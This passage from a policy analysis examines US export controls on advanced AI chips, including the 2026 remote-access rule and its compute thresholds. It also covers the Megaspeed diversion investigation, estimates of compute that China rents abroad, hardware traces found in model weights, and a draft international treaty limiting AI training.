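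The change is most severe for designers with a Chinese parent company. The conditions set in 2025 bar them from approved or authorized status, so no evidence about the chip itself would overcome the presumption. If a Chinese company designed a modest phone processor and TSMC made and packaged it with an advanced process, the rule would treat it as a data centre chip even though TSMC could count its transistors. This is close to the conclusive presumption described earlier, except that TSMC could still apply for a licence.

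BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, defends the change as giving the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. That is a reason to review their orders, but it does not establish that small chips from these designers are likely to be AI chips, which the rule presumes.

Another new provision requires a licence for a 3A090.a chip sent to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. The earlier worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which BIS announced that May it would not enforce. The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS needed a new basis for controlling these chips worldwide. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers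 cannot become authorized and so face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### Renting what a company may not buy

Most of the November rule covers computing power that customers use remotely. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among importers of American AI chips, but adds that traders probably smuggled some of the chips into China.

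Section 744.24, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement covers exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country.

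Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. For an H100, using its 8-bit speed without sparsity:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when restricted companies have access to 758 H100s. Using the 16-bit speed gives almost the same result because each operation then counts twice as much, so the unit avoids the ambiguity over number formats in President Biden's 2023 order. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough. Five Nvidia GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, are also enough.

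This is very little capacity by the standards of leading developers. The cluster threshold in the 2023 order was about 67 times higher. 758 H100s would use only about 0.9 megawatts, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. In 16-bit format at 40% utilization, 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and over ten years for 10²⁶, but they could train a model of Beam's size in about four months. BIS justifies the threshold as a level at which companies can train or run advanced models. This justification is more convincing for running models than for training the largest ones.

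The threshold concerns access to chips, so capacity that a restricted company rents but leaves idle would still appear to count. The licence requirement also depends on all the data centre's customers. If restricted companies already use 800 H100s at a site, a supplier would need a licence to send more chips there even if a local university would use them.

The rule has one exclusion, for commercial recommender systems such as those that choose posts or products for online shoppers. A company must file with BIS to use it, and Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exclusion does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

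### Linked sites and indirect customers

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The sites can be far apart, because a digital link is enough. An ordinary internet connection between two independent companies would presumably not count, but the boundary may be hard to draw for a large cloud company whose sites all share some software.

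Access through an intermediary, such as a reseller in a permitted country, also counts, because the computing power need only be "to or for" a restricted company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. If a Japanese laboratory rented 800 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client, the computing power would be for the Chinese company even though a Japanese one was using the chips.

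Law firms describe the restricted group differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes entities that persons in the embargoed countries own or control. BIS describes the licence requirement in terms of where a company and its ultimate parent are based, but expects data centres to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers. These wider checks help uncover a restricted parent hidden behind a restructuring or spin-off. Under BIS's wording, the checks should reveal a Chinese investor with a small stake, but that stake should not make the customer a restricted company.

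### Two sites, two affiliates and a reseller

Suppose an operator has data centres in Japan and South Korea, and its software moves customers' work between them. A reseller rents 500 H100s in Japan and 300 in South Korea. It sublets the Japanese chips to a company incorporated in Ireland and the Korean chips to one incorporated in Canada. Both companies belong to a group whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, but the operator's contracts name only the reseller.

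| What the operator counts | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Above 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Japanese site alone | 500 | 7,916,000 | No |
| The South Korean site alone | 300 | 4,749,600 | No |
| Both sites, because they are linked | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes |

Each affiliate is a restricted company because of its ultimate parent, and the reseller does not change that. The operator's two sites are linked, so the relevant total is 12,665,600 TPP. A supplier who knew these facts would need a licence to sell the operator more advanced chips for either site.

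The calculation assumes that the operator adds up the two affiliates' chips. BIS refers to computing power for "companies" in its summary of the rule, which supports adding, but to "an entity" in its more detailed description. If the threshold applied to each company separately, neither affiliate would cross it. The case for adding is stronger if both affiliates work for the Chinese parent, since all the computing power would then be "for" one company, and weaker if they belong to two unrelated Chinese groups. A cautious supplier would add up the chips in both cases. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

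The operator could stay under the threshold by cutting the reseller's allocation to 757 H100s or by separating its two sites. The second option shows a weakness in the rule, because a restricted company could rent 750 H100s at each of ten unrelated data centres, 7,500 in all, without crossing the threshold at any of them. Chips spread out this way would be better suited to running a finished model than to training one. If the company connected the sites with its own software, BIS might argue that they had become linked, but the operators might not know about the connection.

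### Duties that continue after the chips are installed

The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers. Suppose the reseller first sublet all 800 chips to a Japanese university and began subletting to the two affiliates a year later. No chip has crossed a border, and the supplier may not have known about the affiliates when it sold the chips. Whoever makes the transfer, usually the chips' owner or the data centre's operator, must still obtain a licence for the new use. Morrison Foerster notes that this includes holders that had no part in the original sale.

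A supplier that ships chips without a licence must therefore warn the recipient that such a change would need BIS's permission. The warning also helps to establish knowledge later, because an operator that received it could hardly claim not to know that its customers mattered.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, or until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS says those that do not could "face future export restrictions". It is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this transition, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

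### When a data centre refuses to identify its customers

Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on its "knowledge". American export law defines this to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by remaining uncertain. In its general guidance, BIS also warns against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff not to let customers mention how they will use a product.

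The November rule requires suppliers to inquire more actively. To show that it lacks knowledge, a supplier should obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. According to Katten's summary, if the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier is "presumed to know of a prohibited end use". National Law Review's summary describes the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before proceeding.

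Both descriptions are correct but incomplete. Under Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), quoted in National Law Review's toaster article, refusal is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier can resolve it "before proceeding". The supplier can therefore rebut the presumption, but only before the sale.

This is stricter than BIS's usual approach. Under its *Know your customer guidance*, an exporter that proceeds despite an unexplained red flag risks being found to have had knowledge, whereas under Note 3, BIS starts by assuming the exporter had it. An earlier BIS list of red flags already covered customers that would not disclose the location of their headquarters or ultimate parent, but the missing information can now also be about the customer's customers.

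In the example, suppose a server maker wants to sell the operator another 100 servers and asks who uses its chips. The operator names the reseller, which refuses to identify its subtenants. The operator has disclosed everything it knows, but Note 3 covers a data centre that is "unable" to provide sufficient information as well as one that declines. The server maker must therefore find out more before it ships. It might obtain the subleases and ownership records. If these revealed the two affiliates, it would have actual knowledge and need a licence. If they showed that a university was using all 800 chips, it could go ahead. If it could obtain neither the subleases nor the ownership records, it could apply for a licence or abandon the sale.

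If the server maker ships the servers anyway and later learns that the university was the only user, it could argue that there was no prohibited use for it to know about. But that argument might not succeed, because the server maker went ahead without resolving the red flag.

The presumption resembles the adverse inference described earlier, except that the supplier bears the consequences when the data centre fails to provide information, which the data centre may not have had. This is not unfair, because the supplier has a choice. It learns of the refusal before the sale, and it can make the information a condition of the contract or give up the order.

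The large developer in the imagined region has no comparable choice, because it sells nothing to whoever holds the undeclared chips. The presumption in Note 3 is also much narrower than the regional rule's would be. It concerns the supplier's state of mind about one data centre, and a refusal from the centre's operator would not establish which restricted company, if any, was using the chips.

The answers to the four questions are therefore as follows:

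| Rule | Trigger | What the rule presumes | Who must answer | What evidence rebuts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | A logic chip made with an advanced process | That it is a controlled data centre chip | The foundry or OSAT | An approved or authorized designer, or a trusted attestation about the finished chip |
| Foundry rule, as changed in November 2026 | The same, with a designer or ultimate parent in one of the listed countries | The same | The foundry or OSAT | Generally, only an approved or authorized designer |
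| Remote access rule, Note 3 | A data centre declines or is unable to give enough customer information | That the supplier knows of a prohibited use | The supplier | Information that resolves the red flag before the sale |

The table omits the 12,000,000 TPP threshold because it defines which uses need a licence and is not a presumption. BIS still has to establish that restricted companies have access to that much capacity. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular chips present an unacceptable risk of restricted use. The company then needs a licence whatever it knew before, but BIS has to identify the transaction first.

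### Authority over computing that nobody ships

Critics doubt that BIS has the legal power to control rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS relies on, covers exports of goods, software and technology, while BIS had long advised that a company renting out computing power ships none of these to its customer. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its powers to remote access, which suggests that it did not already have them.

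BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Its best argument is that the rule applies to chips, which the 2018 act clearly covers, and that export rules have often restricted what a buyer may do with a controlled item. This argument is strong for a new shipment, which BIS could refuse to license because of its destination or use. It is weaker for chips installed years ago in a foreign data centre, where only the remote customer has changed. To regulate those chips, BIS has to treat the change of use as a transfer of the chips. A court might accept the licence requirement for new sales but reject it for changes of customer.

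BIS also maintains that some past rentals were already unlawful. An October 2023 rule prohibited exporting advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now reads this to include chips in a data centre whose main user is such an entity, and sets the test for main user at 50%. National Law Review treats the claim with open disbelief, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

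The retroactive reading creates a problem of proof as well as notice. An operator that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 had no export-control reason to ask its resellers who their customers were. If BIS now investigates a rental from 2024, the operator may be unable to show that restricted companies used less than half the capacity, because it never collected the records. Operators should be required to keep such records before any presumption can be based on their absence.

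### The cost of knowing a customer's customers

Suppliers may also find the checks hard to carry out. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that they may need information about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it. A cloud company, for example, might have promised its clients confidentiality. A small server maker may have little leverage over a large cloud company, which could buy from a supplier that asks fewer questions. Companies had to comply from the day of publication, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend the rule.

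In BIS's favour, data centres already have billing records for each account, and the supplier needs the results of the data centre's checks but need not investigate every account itself. It can negotiate for those results before delivery, while the data centre still wants the chips. Because the duty applies to every supplier of controlled chips, a data centre that refuses to give one supplier the results should find it difficult to buy from another.

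But each intermediary adds to the burden. In the example, the supplier needs information from the operator, which needs it from the reseller, which needs it from the affiliates. Any of them can prevent the supplier from clearing the sale. If companies passed a standard declaration up the chain stating the ultimate parent's name and the number of chips, they would have less work to do and could keep the other details of their contracts private.

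### Data centres inside the United States

The rule's text does not cover chips in American data centres. National Law Review explains that these chips have not been exported, and that an "in-country" transfer means one within a foreign country. A restricted company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the new threshold, but a supplier providing it with 758 in Japan would need a licence.

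This seems to reflect the limits of export law, which deals with goods that leave the country, though it is odd if the danger lies in the computing power itself. American officials can also regulate domestic data centres more directly than foreign ones. But the export rule adds nothing to the customer identification rules that Commerce proposed for American cloud companies. Even if BIS stopped restricted companies from renting data centres abroad, they could move their rentals to the United States.

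### Lies, fines and monthly reports

Enforcement may be the hardest part. BIS acknowledged in 2025 that its earlier controls had not entirely prevented diversion. It would now also have to learn who is using chips in foreign buildings that its officers may have no right to enter. Note 3 makes the supplier's knowledge easier to prove, since a data centre's refusal to answer the supplier's questions would leave a record. It is less useful against a data centre that provides a complete but false customer list, because the supplier would then have no refusal to resolve. Billing records would be harder to fake, so a supplier could reasonably ask for those too.

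BIS has announced that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chip sales to them. Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress would quadruple the maximum fines. Larger fines would give suppliers more reason to check their customers, but BIS would still need staff and evidence to catch suppliers that did not. Government agencies also may not be equally committed. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue it at all.

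The rule's reporting requirement could improve the evidence. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt only if the supplier files monthly reports. These must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the type, TPP and number of the chips.

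If an American company's subsidiary received 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, BIS would have a record linking those chips to a named corporate group. An investigator could then ask the subsidiary where the chips were and who was renting them. If the subsidiary later changed tenants, the reports would not list the new ones, but the investigator would still know which company had the contracts and billing records that could identify them.

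## Megaspeed and the chips rented by Chinese developers

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect that some of its hardware went to China. As with the imagined region, somebody compared the number of chips imported with the number visible and found a large gap. This case should be easier to resolve, because investigators have known since 2024 which company to ask, and it has an office.

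### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's copy of a New York Times investigation. Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia in less than three years, with data centres in Indonesia and Malaysia.

Published figures for Megaspeed's purchases range from almost $2 billion to $13.3 billion, partly because they measure different things. In October 2025 the New York Times put the company's purchases of Nvidia's newest products at almost $2 billion, according to an Arabic summary, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gave a reported minimum of $7.5 billion in November 2026. The $13.3 billion figure comes from internal records from 2024 and 2025 that Reuters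 reviewed. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this figure covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it is not a count of delivered chips. The records include about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

Such records are hard to convert into computing capacity, as two entries show. Both concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Both amounts come to about $3.45 million per system, which fits the price of a 72-chip rack better than that of an eight-chip server. If all the systems were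 GB200 racks, the 615 would hold about 44,000 chips, or 112,000 H100e. But both entries record amendments to an existing agreement, and the 440 systems may be among the 615. If they were additional, the total would be 192,000 H100e.

### Tens of thousands of chips that Nvidia did not see

According to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* instead describes a comparison between the imports and the capacity of the data centres that Megaspeed had disclosed. Neither account gives an exact number.

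As with other counts of missing chips, smuggling, lawful resale or storage could explain the gap. Nvidia may also have missed the chips because it did not visit a single data centre that held them. ChinaTalk reports that Megaspeed once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres. At the power needs given earlier, that could run about 47,000 H100s or 33,000 GB200s.

In September 2024, an officer from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia. Sources told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment there was still in its original boxes, and that American officials worried the company might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. The officials also suspected that some chips had already reached China, but had no conclusive evidence. Boxed chips are consistent with that suspicion, but also with a company buying hardware faster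 than it can install it.

Later retellings make a stronger claim. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* refers to an October 2025 investigation that claimed Megaspeed had helped move around $2 billion of chips into China. This may be the New York Times investigation, but the Arabic summary of that investigation says only that Megaspeed had bought chips worth almost that much and installed them in Malaysia and Indonesia, apparently to serve Chinese customers remotely. Smuggling the chips into China would have broken American law, but renting them out remotely was generally thought legal at the time.

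On 23 December 2025, Megaspeed said that there was no evidence of illegal transfers and that it complied with all export rules, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia said the same month that its internal review had found no diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. Yet Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The listing doesn't contradict Nvidia's statement, because a supplier can stop selling on suspicion alone. It is harder to reconcile with a later New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship.

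### Who was using the chips

Alibaba is the customer with the best-documented connection to Megaspeed. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and is its largest customer. Reuters reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

As with Anthropic's leases, these payments are better evidence of a contract than of who used the chips. The records Reuters reviewed do not identify the end users or establish whether Chinese companies accessed the chips remotely, and they contain no sign that hardware arrived in China. Apex could have passed the capacity to Alibaba's AI developers, its shopping business or outside customers of its cloud service. Alibaba's internal allocation records would show who received it, as Google's would for DeepMind.

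### From suspicion to a blacklist

In mid-November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* gives the sequence of events from their joint statement. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Commerce agents later inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. The agencies promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

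Singapore's police are conducting their own investigation under local laws that they have not specified. Megaspeed announced an internal inquiry on 15 November. LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026) reports, citing the BBC, that Singapore does not forbid transferring advanced AI chips to foreign companies, although such transfers may break American rules.

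On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and Apex on a trade blacklist out of concern that chips might be diverted to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in breach of American restrictions. The government could list both companies on the basis of this risk, without proving in court that a particular shipment went to China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in August 2025, according to the company. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the Chinese government, and China denies them. The episode drew attention to Megaspeed, but it is not evidence of where any chips went.

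### One rack in Shanghai

On 27 November, Bloomberg published firmer evidence about a single machine. A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The lender's filings gave the rack's serial number and placed it in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had made the rack. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* adds that a second company had described a Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed money in late 2025.

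The filings are good evidence because the borrower had to describe the rack accurately to obtain the loan. They identify the kind of chip, the site and the company that pledged the hardware, but not how the hardware got there. Gigabyte would normally know the rack's first buyer, but it declined to tell Bloomberg who that was. It is also unknown whether the United States had authorised the shipment. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site. A rule that counted this rack among Megaspeed's missing chips would rely on a former executive's connections.

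### Two estimates of what China rents abroad

Megaspeed is one supplier in a much larger market. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in May that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. It considered the practice legal, but BIS has since claimed that some past rentals were illegal.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimated China's total by adding up four sources:

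| Source of capacity | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The medians add up to 2.8 million H100e, of which rentals make up 36%. If the other three medians are right, the rental share could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, given the range for rentals.

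The rental figure came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, many thousands of times, and records the spread of the totals. The inputs included known or reported projects in Southeast Asia, above all a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for the Chinese company ByteDance. For American, European and other Asian data centres, the ranges came from tender documents and press reports. A final multiplier allowed for undiscovered rentals, so part of the total is an informed guess. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese customers, and none would answer.

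News reports can change such an estimate substantially. A similar simulation for chips smuggled in 2025 first gave a median of 240,000 H100e. After one report of an alleged $2.6 billion smuggling plot, the author raised the lower limit for smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000.

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino independently estimated how much capacity China's AI services and training would need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement supports the total but doesn't show how much of it is rented, because a chatbot needs about the same computing power whether its chips are in Johor or Shanghai.

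In November, ChinaTalk used a new model and put rentals at roughly a fifth of China's capacity. The new estimate of rented capacity was about 1.2 million H100e, slightly more than in April. If that is a fifth, China's total would be around 6 million H100e, more than twice the April figure. The share therefore fell because the estimate of China's other capacity grew from about 1.8 million H100e to nearly 5 million. Some of this increase may be real growth over seven months and some a change in how the model counts chips, but the published shares don't show how much is due to each.

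The two articles also disagree about whether rented chips are useful for large-scale training. The April article argued that the delay in sending data abroad would probably prevent it. The November article estimates that rentals provide a third of the capacity China can use to train its most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The later view is more convincing because training depends on fast links between chips in the same cluster, and a fraction of a second's delay in sending updates to a developer in Beijing matters little.

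Using Epoch AI's site data, ChinaTalk also found in its November article that three sites in Johor held about 94% of the tracked overseas capacity with likely Chinese tenants. DayOne, which runs the two largest, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk reasonably takes this customer to be ByteDance. But the revenue figure doesn't show what share of the chips ByteDance rents, and ByteDance may use them to recommend videos.

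Paul Triolo, a consultant, believes that Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rely more on advanced Nvidia chips abroad than other Chinese developers do, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A regulator could use his view to decide whom to question first.

### Reading the chip from the model

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, worked from the finished models. In a report of 12 November 2026, he concluded that six models from four Chinese developers carry traces of Blackwell chips, which American companies may not send to China without a licence.

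Before training begins, software fills a model with random starting values from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The chip divides this job among parallel workers, whose number depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81. The arrangement of the values therefore depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

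Training overwrites most of these values, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for matches to the surviving values. With so many attempts, some will match by luck, and he calculated that the best lucky match would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The best match for each of the six models was at least 49 standard deviations above chance.

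He then tested the result on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly, and an H100 reproduced none of them. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the result was reversed. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3. The other models are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash.

This is strong evidence about the chip that created the starting values. The only alternative DePue found was an AMD chip with about half its units switched off. He ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five. American rules restrict the export of that AMD chip to China too.

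It is less certain that a model was trained on the same kind of chip that created its starting values, since a developer could create the values on a few chips and train on others. DePue's best evidence against this is a check on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their training hardware. He reports in Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* that the method agreed with the disclosure every time, which suggests that developers use the same kind of chip for both steps. Still, 24 matches would not be surprising even if the chips differed in one case in ten, and developers that disclose their hardware may behave differently from those with something to hide.

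His estimates of scale are even weaker. He calculated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. Each cluster would cost roughly $200–300 million, which buys about 2,900 to 4,300 chips at his price of $70,000 each. The calculation depends on the amount of training data and on utilization, which the trace does not show, and DePue's group says it is not confident in the result.

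Outsiders have only partly checked the work. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites an analysis by New Runtime, which found that the public code included data for only five sets of weights, omitting DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but has not named them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that the method works only on models whose weights are public. The method may also stop working now that developers know about it, since they could create the starting values on a different chip.

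Even a perfect match does not show who owned the chips, where they were or what contract gave the developer access. DePue's group acknowledges this and adds that the findings do not establish a breach of export controls, in a passage quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. A DeepSeek engineer using a lawfully rented B300 in Johor would leave the same trace as one using a smuggled B300 in China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an American official said DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew. If the official was right, the model should not count as evidence of overseas rental.

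### What Malaysian records could settle

Malaysia is well placed to investigate Megaspeed's missing chips because its customs officers record what enters the country. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix may import AI chips without a permit, according to the trade ministry's statement in Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Since July 2025, however, companies have needed a permit to export advanced American AI chips from Malaysia, whoever receives them, and the ministry has never issued one to Speedmatrix. The ministry is now working with customs to find out whether any of the imported chips left the country.

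Publishing chip imports alongside data centres' power use would help outsiders check such cases, but only roughly. Suppose a company imported 40,000 GB200s, which need about 84 megawatts at full power, and its data centres drew an average of 50. Either about 16,000 chips could be missing, or all 40,000 could be installed and drawing 60% of their maximum, which is within the range Epoch AI considers normal for working data centres. Counting the chips on site would show whether any were missing.

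### Existence, use and user

| Evidence | Existence | Use | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's imports compared with Nvidia's checks | Good evidence that chips reached Megaspeed, but not of where they are now | None | None beyond the importer |
| Megaspeed's internal records | Orders and payments, which may not match deliveries | An intention to supply computing power | Apex as a customer, but not the end user |
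| Serial number and loan filings | One Blackwell rack at a Shanghai site | None | The company that pledged the rack |
| ChinaTalk's rental estimates | A rough national total | A broad judgement of which clusters suit training | Likely tenants at some sites |
| Traces in published models | At least some chips of a given type | Creating the starting values and probably training | The developer, through the model it published |

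The contracts and the model traces point to different companies. Apex's contracts point to Alibaba, but the newest Alibaba model that DePue examined carries traces of Hopper chips. Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group carry traces of Blackwell chips, but none of these companies appears in the published details of Megaspeed's contracts. Alibaba may have used its Blackwell capacity to serve customers or to train models it has not released, and the other four may have rented from another supplier. An agency could therefore be wrong to assign the missing chips to Megaspeed's largest customer, and it would have no better reason to assign them to the developers whose models carry Blackwell traces.

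## Two treaty proposals and the chips they cannot locate

A treaty between rival states has to allow for governments that might hide chips themselves, a possibility Malaysia's government can ignore in any search for Megaspeed's missing chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on preventing dangerous AI, published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which the United States and China regulate AI together. Both proposals would have governments find almost all of the world's AI chips and keep them where the other side can check them, but some chips would probably remain unaccounted for.

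### A limit of sixteen chips

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to delay AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some models that anyone can already download exceeded the upper limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

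The coalition would register and monitor every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, has a closely related draft treaty with notes that explain this number in terms of training time. The calculation assumes 8-bit training at 50% utilization:

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

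The owner of an unregistered cluster could do a run that needed approval in about a week, but a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years. In 16-bit format at 40% utilization, the prohibited run would take five years.

The limit of sixteen H100s also reflects who owns chips. That many cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so a hobbyist would not cross the limit by accident. The American remote access rule of November 2026 has a threshold about 47 times higher.

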